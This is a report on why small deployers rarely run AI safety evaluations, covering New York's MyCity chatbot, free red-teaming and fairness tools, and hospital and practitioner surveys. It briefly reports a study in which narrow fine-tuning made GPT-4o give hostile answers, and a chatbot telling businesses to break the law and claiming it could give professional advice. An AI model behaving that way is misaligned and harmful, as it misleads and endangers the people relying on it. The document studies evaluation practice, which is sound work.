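# Designing safety evaluation tools that under-resourced deployers will actually run

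## Who deploys AI with few resources, and what an evaluation asks of them

A safety evaluation is a planned test of how an AI system behaves. It may check whether the system's answers are true, whether it leaks private data, or whether a hostile user can get past its rules. Large AI companies have whole teams for this work, but most organisations that offer AI to the public do not. They build on a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model that can support many products, and usually reach it through a paid interface. An organisation that puts an AI system into use for its staff or the public, usually without having trained the model, is called a deployer. Free software for testing these systems has existed for years, but many deployers never run it. Researchers in human-computer interaction and software engineering have looked for the reasons, and for design features that affect whether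 deployers run a tool.

Safety evaluation is hardest for under-resourced deployers, which have no safety specialist, little engineering time and a small budget for testing. Examples include a letting agency whose website chatbot answers tenants at night, a food charity that uses a model to sort requests for help, and a rural clinic that uses software to draft consultation notes. An office in a rich city can also be under-resourced if nobody there has time to test. Much of the use is routine. City & State, in *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026), reviewed New York City's 2025 list of algorithmic tools and counted at least one agency and four mayoral offices that used ChatGPT for tasks such as drafting emails and thinking up interview questions. An employee can catch a mistake in a drafted email before sending it, but a public chatbot's mistakes reach residents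 directly.

### The parts of an LLM application

Such a chatbot is built on a large language model (LLM), which produces text in reply to text. The whole product, including its instructions, documents, filters and interface, is called an LLM application.

Suppose a shop owner types a question into a city's website. An input filter may first check the question for abuse or attempts at manipulation. A search step then finds a few passages in the city's web pages that seem relevant, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The application combines those passages with the question and the system prompt, a standing set of instructions in which the deployer has written something like "answer only questions about city business rules". The model uses this combined text to generate a reply. An output filter may check the reply before the shop owner sees it. Both filters are guardrails, which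 check inputs or outputs while the system is in use.

The model's maker tested only the model, before the deployer wrote any instructions or chose any documents, and it cannot know which answers are correct under one town's bylaws. A model with excellent results in its maker's tests can still give a landlord the wrong law if the search step retrieves an outdated page. Most discussion of testing has concerned models, as IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, notes in its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), although citizens use applications.

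A deployer can also undo what the maker got right by fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on their own examples. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security holes. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, about 20% of the new model's answers were malicious or hostile to humans, while the original model gave no such answers. The training examples were deliberately bad, and a charity that fine-tunes a model on its own letters runs a much smaller risk. Still, the narrow training changed behaviour in areas a deployer might not think to test, and the maker's test results no longer described the model in use.

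### New York City's MyCity chatbot

In autumn 2023 New York City launched a chatbot for business owners inside MyCity, its portal for public services. The chatbot ran on Microsoft's Azure AI service. In *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use*, the Mayor's Office promised owners "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages".

Five months later, journalists at The Markup, a non-profit newsroom, typed in questions that a business owner might ask. They published the results in March 2024 as *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law By This NYC AI Chatbot*. The chatbot answered that landlords did not have to accept tenants who pay with Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy, though city law forbids landlords to discriminate by source of income, with a minor exception for small buildings. It said restaurants could refuse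 cash, though the city council had banned the practice four years earlier. It also said employers could take workers' tips and funeral homes could conceal their prices. Rosalind Black, housing director at Legal Services NYC, then tried the chatbot, and it told her that landlords could lock tenants out and charge any rent they liked.

The answers varied between attempts. One reporter once got the correct answer about vouchers, but when ten of the newsroom's staff separately asked the same question, all ten got the wrong answer. A tester who asked only once could have recorded a pass.

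The journalists used the chatbot for its advertised purpose and compared its answers with the law. They did not need red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail, by hand or automatically.

Mayor Eric Adams kept the chatbot online and promised to fix it. The Markup followed up within days in *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence It's Encouraging Illegal Behavior* (2024). By then the city had added a warning to the web page not to treat the responses as legal or professional advice. But when the journalists asked the chatbot whether they could use it for professional business advice, it answered yes. The article also quotes a contractor who described the city's approach to the project as "How do we get to yes?" at a recorded panel that March.

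Official scrutiny came much later, when the New York City Comptroller, the city's elected auditor, published the *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's MyCity System* (2025) on 30 December 2025. When the auditors asked the chatbot a question about restaurant rubbish, it replied that it had no information, but it gave a detailed answer when they repeated the question word for word. Typing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the result. The technology office defended the chatbot by citing an accuracy rate of over 95%. The auditors found that the office had divided by the number of prompts on record, and that dividing by the number of questions asked gave a rate between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025. Both calculations rely on the office's own judgement of which answers were right, so the true rate could be lower still. Of 70 user ratings, 50 were thumbs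 down, but users asked more than 2,200 questions over those two months, and annoyed users may be more likely to leave a rating.

When the auditors recommended red teaming, the office replied that it already did this. Its evidence was a one-page summary of a 2023 test, which had too little detail for the auditors to tell whether anyone had checked for inaccurate answers.

A budget gap eventually led the city to shut down the chatbot. A member of the incoming mayor's transition team had read the journalists' work and proposed cutting the chatbot to save money, The Markup reported in *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot we caught telling businesses* (2026). Mayor Zohran Mamdani called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. It was offline by 4 February 2026, some 22 months after the first report. A city law also requires a new office to assess the algorithmic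 tools that agencies use. That office was due by June 2026, but City & State found no sign of it in July. In October the administration proposed a rule for private companies. *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (Sundaram, 2026) reports that the rule would require automated customer service to avoid repeatedly giving irrelevant or incorrect information and to offer customers a human being.

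New York had spent more than $100 million on MyCity as a whole and hired about 50 vendors. The technology office told the auditors that the city relied on vendors partly because it lacked staff of its own. A smaller deployer also depends on outsiders but has far less money to pay them.

### Six things that a test needs

Eastmere is an invented city of 40,000 people. Its housing office has a chatbot that answers residents' questions about housing benefit, such as who qualifies, which papers to bring, and what to do when a household's income changes. A contractor built it on a foundation model that the city pays for by use, added a search step over about sixty pages of the city's website, and then moved on to other work. One part-time IT officer maintains the chatbot, along with the payroll system and the printers.

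The officer wants to test it and looks for an evaluation suite, which is a packaged set of test inputs, scoring methods and software for checking an AI system. Whichever suite the officer picks, someone must supply six things.

1. A risk to test. Eastmere's chatbot could be rude, leak personal details or misstate the rules. A wrong answer that stops a family from applying is probably the worst of these, but no software can know that about Eastmere.
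2. A connection to the system. The suite has to send questions to the chatbot and collect the replies, which takes a web address, an access key and often the host's permission. Connecting to the bare model is easier, but it leaves out the city's instructions, documents and filters.
3. Test inputs. These are the questions themselves, preferably in residents' own words, with the misspellings left in.
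4. A scoring method. A person can read each answer against the rules, or a program can look for a required phrase. An LLM judge, a language model that scores another system's answers, is a third option.
5. A pass mark, which is the score, fixed before testing, that a system must reach to be released. If the officer has none and the result is 88%, there is nothing to compare it with.
6. Someone to act on the result. That person needs the authority to rewrite the instructions, correct a web page or switch the chatbot off.

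The journalists in New York did the first four using a public web page and their knowledge of city law. The city controlled the pass mark and had the power to act. Its technology office and its auditors disagreed over whether the chatbot's accuracy was above 95% or closer to 85%, and the audit mentions no figure at which the city would have withdrawn it. A deployer can hand some of the six to others. Singapore's public agencies, for example, can use Litmus, a shared testing service.

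### The free tools

A deployer is most likely to encounter one of seven free, open-source tools. In the table, a jailbreak is an input that gets a model past its safety rules, and prompt injection means inserting instructions into text the model will read.

| Tool | What it is for | Who looks after it | Latest release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Benchmarks and red teaming for LLM applications | AI Verify Foundation, Singapore | 0.7.6, as listed in February 2026 |
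| Inspect | Writing and running evaluations of models and agents | UK AI Security Institute | 7 November 2026 |
| garak | Scanning a model for jailbreaks, prompt injection and data leaks | NVIDIA | 16 October 2026 |
| PyRIT | Scripting attacks that unfold over several messages | Microsoft | 4 September 2026 |
| Promptfoo | Evaluations and red teaming of LLM applications | OpenAI | 25 October 2026 |
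| Fairlearn | Measuring and reducing unfairness in predictive models | Volunteers; began at Microsoft Research | 7 June 2026 |
| AI Fairness 360 | The same, with a large library of methods | LF AI Foundation; began at IBM | 8 April 2024 |

The dates for Inspect, garak, PyRIT and Promptfoo come from Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026). Moonshot's version number comes from Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source projects. The dates for Fairlearn and AIF360 come from the *fairlearn* and *aif360* listings on piwheels, a package index.

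Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360 are fairness toolkits, software that measures and sometimes reduces differences in how a model treats groups of people. They suit models that classify, score or rank, so they would help Eastmere if the housing office began to rank applications by computer, but would do little for its chatbot. Fairlearn started in 2018 as the companion to a research paper on an algorithm for reducing unfairness. According to Fairlearn's *About Us*, its founders then learned that practitioners rarely had a use for the algorithm and often needed help just measuring unfairness.

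Evaluation tools can change owners or stop being updated, and an IT officer who builds a routine around one may then have to start again with another. OpenAI, which sells models, now also owns Promptfoo, a popular tool for testing them. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, its founders, Webster and D'Angelo, promised that the tool would stay open source and keep supporting other companies' models. The free edition allows 10,000 probes a month. AI Fairness 360 has belonged to the LF AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, since 2020, and has had no release since April 2024. *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?* (2025) examined 50 fairness projects and reports that 53% became inactive within their first three years.

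The tools mostly supply the middle items in the list of six, which are ways to connect, inputs and scoring. Inspect comes with more than 200 ready-made evaluations. *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026) is a tutorial that shows a team how to run a first scan for prompt injection. It is meant for a team that has just released an internal chatbot and wants to test it today on hardware it already owns. Eastmere's officer could follow it too. The scan would give some information about how the chatbot handles hostile users, but it wouldn't check whether the chatbot has the income limits right, because no general tool contains Eastmere's rules.

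### Three degrees of uptake

Uptake means real use of a tool, and it has three degrees. The first is running the tool once. The second is running it again after something changes, for example when Eastmere edits the chatbot's instructions or the provider replaces the underlying model. The third is acting on the results, as when the officer sees that answers about students are wrong, finds the outdated web page that caused them and corrects it.

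Public figures seldom show whether people fixed anything after running a tool. Ecosyste.ms' *aif360* page shows about 21,600 downloads of AI Fairness 360 in a month, but a download may come from an automatic process whose output nobody reads, so the figure does not establish even that people run the tool. Promptfoo's founders counted more than 350,000 developers who had used their tool and 130,000 active each month. That is good evidence that people run it and weaker evidence that many return. How many of them fixed anything is unknown.

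Two common ways to make repeated use of a tool depend less on people remembering to run it are continuous integration and defaults. Continuous integration software runs checks automatically each time a product is changed, so editing the chatbot's instructions would start the test. A default is what happens if the user chooses nothing, so a check that is on by default runs unless the user switches it off.

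A tool is effective if using it causes the improvement it was built for, which is separate from whether people adopt it or find it easy to use. In 2024, Adams handed the journalists' article to the team responsible, and New York improved some of the answers. The following year, the city's auditors could still ask the same question twice and get two different replies.

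## How often deployers run evaluations

Most data on how often deployers test their AI are self-reported, in surveys and interviews that don't ask for evidence. New York's technology office made a similar claim about red-teaming its chatbot, but had little evidence for it. The most detailed data come from American hospitals, and there are hardly any from small firms and charities.

### Hospitals

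Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and colleagues analysed 2,425 US hospitals' answers to a 2023 American Hospital Association survey about information technology, and published the study in Health Affairs in January 2025. About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models, which estimate such things as a patient's risk of falling or of missing an appointment. Of those users, 61% had checked their models for accuracy and 44% had checked them for bias, according to the university's own account, McDill's *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (2025). The checks had to use data from the hospital or its health system, rather than the developer's test results, because a model built on one hospital's patients may do worse on another's.

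Healthcare Dive reports that local checks were more common at hospitals with high operating margins, at members of larger health systems, and at hospitals that had developed their own models. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* explains that Nong's team thought in-house developers checked more often because building a model and testing one take similar skills. Hospitals that predicted risks for inpatients were also more likely to run checks than those that used models for billing or for following up outpatients, perhaps because staff wrongly assume that administrative software can do little harm. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* lists other reasons the team suggested for not checking, including cost, a lack of financial incentives and a belief that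 nobody requires the checks.

These advantages tend to come together. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that hospitals in a system were 43 percentage points more likely than independent hospitals to have developed predictive models themselves. That estimate uses data from the 2025 questionnaire and adjusts for size, ownership, margins and other differences. An independent rural hospital usually buys a model that someone else designed, often for different patients, and has fewer people who could check whether it works.

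In *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, federal researchers Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) later found that 82% of hospitals with predictive AI checked it for accuracy in 2024, and 74% checked it for bias. These rates are higher than Nong's 61% and 44% mostly because of how hospitals were counted. Hospitals could answer that they had evaluated all, most, some, few or none of their models, and the 82% includes those that had evaluated only a few. Counting only hospitals that checked all or most of their models gives federal rates for 2023 of 63% for accuracy and 44% for bias, which are so close to Nong's that her team probably counted the same way.

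On this stricter count, the rates rose to 71% for accuracy and 57% for bias in 2024. The share of hospitals that checked at least one model barely changed, so the gain came mainly from hospitals that already checked some of their models and began checking more of them.

Independent hospitals accounted for almost none of the rise. The table uses the stricter count. A critical access hospital is a very small hospital, usually far from any other hospital.

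| Hospitals using predictive AI | Accuracy, 2023 | Accuracy, 2024 | Bias, 2023 | Bias, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63% | 71% | 44% | 57% |
| Members of a multi-hospital system | 66% | 76% | 46% | 62% |
| Independent | 44% | 41% | 30% | 31% |
| Critical access | 59% | 59% | 41% | 47% |
| Owned by state or local government | 55% | 53% | 35% | 43% |

Only 37% of independent hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, so their row for that year represents roughly 170 hospitals, and the three-point fall in accuracy checks could be due to chance. The gap between independent hospitals and system members grew from 22 points to 35, which is harder to attribute to chance.

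The wording of the question may exaggerate that gap. A check on data from the "hospital or health system" counts, so a small member hospital can truthfully answer yes if its head office tested the model on patients in another town. Chains may also give one answer for all their hospitals. The share of for-profit hospitals that reported checking was the same for accuracy and bias, at 85% in 2023 and 83% in 2024, while hospitals with every other type of owner reported far less checking for bias than for accuracy. A few head offices could produce this pattern if they filled in the forms for many hospitals. Checking also varied with the supplier of the hospital's record software. In 2024, 80% of hospitals that used the market leader's software checked all or most of their models for accuracy, against 52% of the others. The evaluation tools that the market leader supplies may have helped its customers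 do this.

The hospital's chief information officer typically filled in the form. In 2024, 15% of respondents did not know whether anyone had checked the models for accuracy, and 21% did not know whether anyone had checked them for bias. Only about 3% said that nobody had checked any model for accuracy. That figure could be low because nearly all hospitals do some checking, or because respondents were more comfortable answering "don't know" than "none".

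51% of hospitals returned the 2024 questionnaire, down from 58% the year before. The researchers gave more weight to replies from the kinds of hospital that responded less often, based on traits such as size and region. This weighting can't correct for any hospitals that didn't respond because they had no testing to report.

The result also depends on which hospitals are included. In *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) used the same 2024 answers but added hospitals whose predictive models run outside the record system. About 66% of this larger group checked most or all models for accuracy, five points below the federal figure. They also counted how many of three practices each hospital applied to most of its models: checking accuracy, checking bias, and monitoring after launch. About 47% applied all three and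 33% applied none. Of those that applied none, 28% had already added generative AI to their record systems.

Richwine and colleagues found that the share of hospitals with generative AI in their record systems rose from 32% in 2024 to 61% in 2025, and that 77% used it in some form. A third of hospitals had a chatbot for patients, the application most like New York's or Eastmere's. The study doesn't report evaluation rates, so this questionnaire's most recent ones are from 2024 and cover only predictive models.

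Better data may be coming. The American Hospital Association's *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025) includes a question about the number of generative AI tools for which a hospital has information such as test results. But a hospital can have a vendor's test results without testing anything itself. The American Hospital Association's (2026) questionnaire covers local evaluation of predictive models, and according to a note on the form, a question about generative AI comes next.

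### Teams that build LLM products

Research on LLM applications has so far relied on much smaller samples. For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), presented at CHI, a leading human-computer interaction conference, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people whose teams build products on foundation models. The interviews took place between February and May 2025 and lasted 45 to 60 minutes. The interviewees included six researchers, four designers, four software engineers, three data scientists and two people who worked in marketing. Their products included a speech system for clinics, voice control for cars, and a question-answering tool for municipal services that is probably fairly close to Eastmere's chatbot. Seven worked in organisations with more than 500 people, and six in organisations with 50 or fewer.

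The researchers sorted what they heard into ten practices.

| Practice | What people do | Interviewees (of 19) |
|---|---|---|
| Vibe checks | Try the product informally and judge it by feel | 12 |
| User feedback | Collect ratings and comments, or watch people use the product | 17 |
| Expert evaluation | Ask lawyers or other specialists to judge the output, often repeatedly | 15 |
| Automated tests | Calculate scores by program or with an LLM judge | 13 |
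| Extracting criteria | Turn a vague aim, such as "appropriate", into something a tester can check | 14 |
| Choosing metrics | Pick measures that the team can explain and act on | 14 |
| Building toolkits | Turn one-off tests into a reusable routine | 11 |
| Aligning colleagues | Agree on what the team is evaluating | 13 |
| Documenting | Save definitions, prompts and test data | 6 |
| Advocating | Argue for time and money to evaluate | 10 |

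Fewer interviewees described documenting than any other practice. A team that doesn't save its test questions can't repeat the test after changing the product, so repeat testing may be rarer than the higher numbers in the table suggest.

In a vibe check, someone types requests into the product and judges whether the replies feel right. One interviewee called these checks "irreplaceable". Some were quite systematic. The designer of a creative-writing assistant ran the same kind of prompt for different characters, asked whether each line would sound like a real person if spoken aloud, and recorded scores out of ten in a very large spreadsheet. A data scientist who worked on law enforcement tools used first impressions to decide what to look for, then generated batches of answers with different models and settings for users to rate.

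Van der Maden and colleagues argue that researchers should help teams make vibe checks more systematic, rather than treat manual testing as a stopgap until better metrics arrive, as earlier researchers mostly had. An LLM's answers vary and often have no single correct version, they argue, so people notice things that a score doesn't capture. This is convincing for a writing assistant but less so for Eastmere, where an answer about income limits is either right or wrong, and a wrong one can seem fine to a tester who doesn't know the rules. The Markup's journalists also started by typing in questions, but they could check the answers against city law.

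None of the 19 ran a comprehensive benchmark suite on their product. The researchers meant suites such as MMLU, a large set of exam-style questions for language models. Some teams looked at published benchmark results when choosing a model, but one interviewee described such benchmarks as "bordering on useless" for the product itself. An MMLU score describes only the bare model, so it would be unfair to call this negligence. That leaves open how many of the 19 would have run a suite made for applications, such as Promptfoo or Moonshot. Three of them used an LLM judge. One interviewee said that another product team's way of coping was to "launch without evaluating".

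These counts can't be used to estimate rates across the industry. The researchers found their interviewees through professional networks, social media and conferences, and offered them only an early look at the results in return. People who volunteer an hour to discuss evaluation probably care about it more than most. The researchers acknowledge this and add that they may have missed teams that had abandoned formal evaluation. Typical practice is therefore likely to be weaker than what the interviewees described, and even in this group 17 of the 19 had trouble turning results into improvements.

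Large companies also rely heavily on testing by hand. Nahar and colleagues used 26 interviews and 332 survey responses to study teams at Microsoft that were adding LLMs to software products. According to van der Maden and colleagues' summary, manual testing took 76.6% of the teams' effort, 46.5% reported choosing metrics ad hoc, and only 36.3% had proper evaluation mechanisms. Many teams had no effective way to test a model whose answers vary, apart from basic checks that it was running. Microsoft makes PyRIT and employs many specialists who could help a team use it. One company can't represent the rest, but Eastmere's IT officer is unlikely to have better arrangements.

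Before the LLM boom, Zhou and colleagues interviewed 18 people who worked on text-generating systems and surveyed 61, and found that 71% already trusted manual inspection more than automated methods. Most participants were academics, and 77% evaluated mainly to report results in papers, so the study offers little evidence about how companies decide whether to release a product.

Researchers could check what people tell interviewers against public code. Many developers publish the source code of their LLM applications, and a researcher can count how many of these projects include automated tests. The count would need to separate tests of the model's answers from tests of the ordinary software around it, since a project can have hundreds of tests for its login page and none for the chatbot's answers. It would also miss private code and manual testing, which, judging by these interviews, is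 a large part of all testing.

### Small firms

The available surveys of small businesses mostly measure whether firms use AI. In autumn 2024, the US Federal Reserve added an open-ended question to its Small Business Credit Survey, asking firms whether they were using or planning to use AI, which tools, and for what purpose. More than 8,500 firms with fewer than 500 employees replied. Sanchez-Moyano, Holmes and Simms (2026) analyzed the answers for the San Francisco Fed in *AI Adoption Among Small Businesses* and estimated that nearly 40% of firms were using or planning to use AI. They could not reliably separate current users from firms that only planned to use AI, and they left about 10% of the answers unclassified.

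The question didn't mention testing, but a few owners described checking AI's work. One firm still had a writer review AI-written copy. Another respondent, who used AI for research, warned that the answers needed confirming because they were often wrong. This kind of review doesn't cover the customer-service chatbots that some of the firms ran.

Other owners had little control over the AI they used. One complained that a bookkeeping program added AI features that nobody could switch off. Another, quoted in the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Early Findings on Small Business Use of AI* (2026), had AI "embedded in the billing software our company uses". Such an owner may have no instructions to edit and no way to connect an evaluation suite, so most of the free tools would be useless to them. Some owners had not yet chosen a product, including one who wrote, "I don't know how, and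 there is nobody to teach me."

The next round of the survey, in autumn 2025, included more questions about AI. Fed Small Business' *2026 Report on Employer Firms* (2026) found that 46% of 6,525 firms with at least one employee used AI, mostly for writing and marketing, and only 7% of those users had fully integrated it into their business. The most common difficulty among users was accuracy, which 46% of them reported, so many small firms know that their tools make mistakes. The report's summary gives no figure for how many checked for mistakes before customers found them.

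*AI in Business* (2025), a survey report by ICIC, a US non-profit that supports businesses in poorer urban areas, is slightly more relevant to oversight. It found that at businesses with employees, owners or managers most often introduced AI themselves or oversaw its introduction. This shows who was in charge, but a manager can approve a chatbot without testing it. About 89% of owners in the survey said that someone at their business used AI, nearly twice the Fed's figure for the end of the same year. The two surveys reached different firms and asked different questions. If estimates of AI use differ this much, estimating how many firms test it would require a far more careful sample.

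Researchers need a list of organisations to draw such a sample from. The American Hospital Association's annual survey provides one for hospitals. It covers 4,376 non-federal general hospitals, so researchers know which of them did not answer the questions on AI. The Fed's survey is a convenience sample of firms that could be reached and chose to take part. No register exists of the clinics, charities, letting agencies and town halls that run LLM applications, so researchers cannot tell what share of them a survey has missed. New York City's list of algorithmic tools is a partial substitute, but it covers only that city's agencies.

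## What happens when practitioners are given a toolkit

Surveys can estimate how many organisations test their AI, but they show little about where people get stuck when they try. Researchers in human-computer interaction have looked more closely by interviewing people who build machine learning systems and watching them use fairness toolkits. Much of the early evidence comes from four studies.

Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, interviewed 35 people from 25 product teams at 10 major companies, then surveyed 267 practitioners elsewhere. They asked interviewees to recall times when their team had found unfairness in a product, and to imagine going back with an oracle that would answer any question, but they didn't give anyone a toolkit. Lee and Singh (2021), in *The Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits*, first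 used a focus group to identify well-known toolkits. They then compared the features of six, interviewed practitioners about their ideal toolkit, and checked the results with a survey.

The other two studies had people use toolkits. *Towards Fairness in Practice* (Richardson and colleagues, 2021) had 20 practitioners make critical decisions in a simulated scenario using toolkits. *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2022) ran 11 think-aloud sessions with Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, in which participants voiced their thoughts as they worked. A follow-up survey drew between 21 and 56 answers per question.

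All four studies came out before ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and the toolkits of the time measured models that score or classify people. Three of Holstein's interviewees worked on chatbots, but older ones. The studies are also less independent than they look, because Holstein, Lee and Singh co-authored Deng's paper.

### Finding a tool

Teams rarely look for a tool until they suspect a problem. Many of Holstein's interviewees learned about unfairness in their products from customer complaints or the press. "You'll know if there's fairness issues if someone raises hell online," said a software engineer who worked on image classification. In the survey, 51% said it was very or extremely accurate that their team often found serious problems only after release, despite running user studies. The public likewise learned about MyCity's advice on vouchers and tips from journalists.

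Teams that do start looking can have trouble finding anything suitable, and Lee and Singh listed the search among the obstacles. *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?* suggests one reason, since its researchers had to search GitHub systematically to find projects beyond a few familiar names such as AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn. Someone with only an afternoon to spare won't search that thoroughly, and may well pick a project that nobody maintains. Some of Holstein's interviewees had searched research papers for a way to measure fairness in their product, and often found nothing that applied. One, who worked on language technology, just wanted "a nice white paper" that summarised what others had done.

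Finding tools was still a problem in 2024, when Harvey, Sheng and colleagues interviewed 12 people who evaluated systems built on LLMs (*Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, 2025). A research scientist at a large technology company said it was hard to get time to look for resources that probably existed already: "So usually we end up making our own thing." A better tool would not have helped this person unless it was also easier to find.

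### Learning to use it

To use a fairness toolkit, a practitioner typically loads a model's decisions, the correct outcomes, and a column recording each person's group. The practitioner then picks a metric. One common choice is the demographic parity difference, the gap between the highest and lowest rates of favourable decisions across groups.

Suppose Eastmere used a model to pick housing applications for fast processing, and it picked 60% of younger applicants and 40% of older ones. The demographic parity difference would be 0.2, which looks bad. But if those were exactly the applicants entitled to fast processing, the model would have made no mistakes, and a metric that compares error rates between the groups would show a difference of zero. The software can calculate both numbers correctly, but which one to use depends on what the city thinks it owes older applicants.

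*Fairness Set and Forgotten* (Cannavale, Voria and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that sorted 26 fairness metrics into seven groups and pointed out that most fairness criteria are incompatible with one another. Newcomers therefore need help choosing a metric, but Lee and Singh found that the toolkits gave little. They also found that the toolkits had a steep learning curve. Some results overwhelmed people with information while others were oversimplified, and fixing one of these problems can easily cause the other.

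Deng and colleagues saw participants copy example code and found that time pressure was also an obstacle. Copying is a sensible way to start with unfamiliar software, but users also inherit the choices behind the example. A script that compares loan approvals for men and women needs only small edits to run on Eastmere's applications. It will produce a plausible number even if the city should have compared age groups.

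A person who copies a metric without understanding it may still act on the result, especially if they trust the number. Richardson and colleagues found that toolkits had a very strong influence on practitioners' decisions, although the toolkits' design and presentation of results needed much improvement. The influence may be weaker at work, since participants in a simulation have no manager to persuade and no deadline except the researchers' own. Lee and Singh warned that a poor toolkit could create "false confidence in flawed algorithms". *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues, 2023) examines the risk of treating a toolkit as a box to tick.

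*From Literature to Practice* (Nguyen, 2024) assessed fairness testing tools for use in industry and found that they still needed better usability, better documentation and more configuration options. Cost was not a problem, and the tools ran in several environments.

### Fitting it to the task

A practitioner who has learned the toolkit may find that it doesn't measure the harms their team is worried about. Holstein and colleagues draw on a distinction between allocative harms, which concern who gets a limited opportunity or resource, such as a loan or a job interview, and representational harms, which concern how a system portrays people, such as when an image captioner labels female doctors as nurses. Most research on fairness metrics had dealt with allocative harms, but many of the problems that worried teams working on web search, image captions and conversational AI were representational.

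Missing data stopped other teams. Most methods require each person's sex, ethnicity or other characteristics, which many companies don't collect or aren't allowed to. School policies and US privacy law, for instance, typically prevent companies from collecting this data about pupils. Of the survey respondents who saw the question, 70% said that a way to check fairness without individual data would be very or extremely useful. Some interviewees' teams had tried using figures for whole regions or organisations instead, but each soon gave up for lack of time. An automated hiring team built a program to guess people's sex and ethnicity from their names and internet addresses, but found it buggy and decided not to use it.

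Eastmere would run into the same difficulty with its chatbot, which doesn't ask residents for their ethnicity. If the city started asking in order to test for bias, it would have to protect a new set of sensitive records.

The toolkits also offered the wrong kind of fix. Research had concentrated on adjusting models without changing their training data, but most of Holstein's interviewees thought their team should start with the data. Among survey respondents whose teams had tried to fix a fairness problem, the most common remedy was collecting more data, reported by 73%. A deployer that rents a foundation model can't add to its training data, but it can correct the documents that its search step retrieves. A toolkit built for predictive models can't be expected to cover this.

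A metric that suits the product must also work with the rest of the team's software. Lee and Singh's participants had trouble adding toolkits to an existing pipeline (the steps from raw data to finished product) and found that the toolkits covered only some of those steps.

### Explaining the result

The person who runs the test often needs someone else's agreement to fix the problems it finds. Lee and Singh reported that results needed "translation" for people without technical training, and Deng's participants had to think about how to explain them to colleagues.

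One of Holstein's interviewees, who managed a translation product, said that if the oracle could confirm that a problem was severe and supply a hundred examples, it would be "much easier internally to get enough people to accept this". Among survey respondents who saw the question, 62% said that a tool for finding more instances of a known problem would be very or extremely useful. Eastmere's officer might likewise persuade people more easily with ten conversations in which the chatbot turned away families who qualified than with a report that it was right 88% of the time.

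Such evidence helps only if a manager is willing to act on it. Most of Holstein's interviewees said their organisations did not generally reward work on fairness, and many did it in their own time. In the survey, 21% said their team prioritised fairness a lot or a great deal, and 36% said their team did not prioritise it at all. Holstein and colleagues had sought out teams whose products had attracted bad press, and they acknowledge that their interviewees may have been unusually motivated. People at companies with no such history may try less hard.

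### Traces in public code

In March 2025, Cannavale and colleagues searched GitHub for projects that imported any of seven fairness toolkits and found 1,096. About a quarter reproduced the experiments in a research paper, and nearly another quarter held course materials or other academic work. The researchers classed only 31 as practical machine learning projects, and 20 remained after they removed copies and projects that didn't actually run the toolkit.

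Even 20 may be too high, because some of those projects are probably students' coursework. Half of them have their first and last recorded changes between September and December 2024, and two of these share what looks like a university course code in their names.

In these 20 projects, developers used the toolkits mostly to measure unfairness and seldom to reduce it. They usually added the measurements early and then rarely changed them, hence "set and forgotten" in the title. They tended to add code to reduce unfairness late and remove it soon afterwards. This fits the idea that many people run a tool and few act on the results. However, a test that nobody edits may still run every week, and a file's history doesn't record that. The search also missed private code.

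### Evaluating language models

Harvey and colleagues asked 12 participants about a different generation of tools, public instruments for measuring representational harms. These include sets of test questions, programs that detect toxic text, and benchmarks, which pair a dataset with a way of scoring. Six participants worked at large technology companies, three at AI start-ups, two at large companies in other industries and one at a non-profit. They knew of many instruments, but no more than one or two of them used any single instrument.

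The researchers divide the reasons into two groups. Some instruments were not useful, because they measured the wrong thing or measured it badly. Others might have been useful, but something in their workplace prevented people from using them.

Every participant had rejected at least one instrument as not useful, and such problems had kept five from using any public instrument. One found that many samples in a dataset meant for finding gender bias in hate speech detectors merely contained words about gender. Another found a few nonsensical rows in every public benchmark their team used, and began to doubt the other rows. Half of the participants were uneasy about using public test sets because a model may have seen the questions and answers during training. This problem, known as data contamination, hardly arises with a fairness toolkit, since its users supply their own data.

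All 12 participants had also rejected instruments that were too general for their product. One had to write tests for workplace conversations because the public ones covered casual chat. Holstein's interviewees had made much the same complaint about fairness metrics five years earlier. Results were again hard to explain. As one participant put it, "You end up with a number," and then have to decide when it becomes a problem.

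Other barriers came from the workplace. One company had promised its customers not to send their data outside the company, which ruled out some public tools. Another participant's team had to recreate a dataset because of its licence. People also put off measuring a harm if they did not know how they would reduce it. This is understandable when time is short, but it leaves some harms unmeasured.

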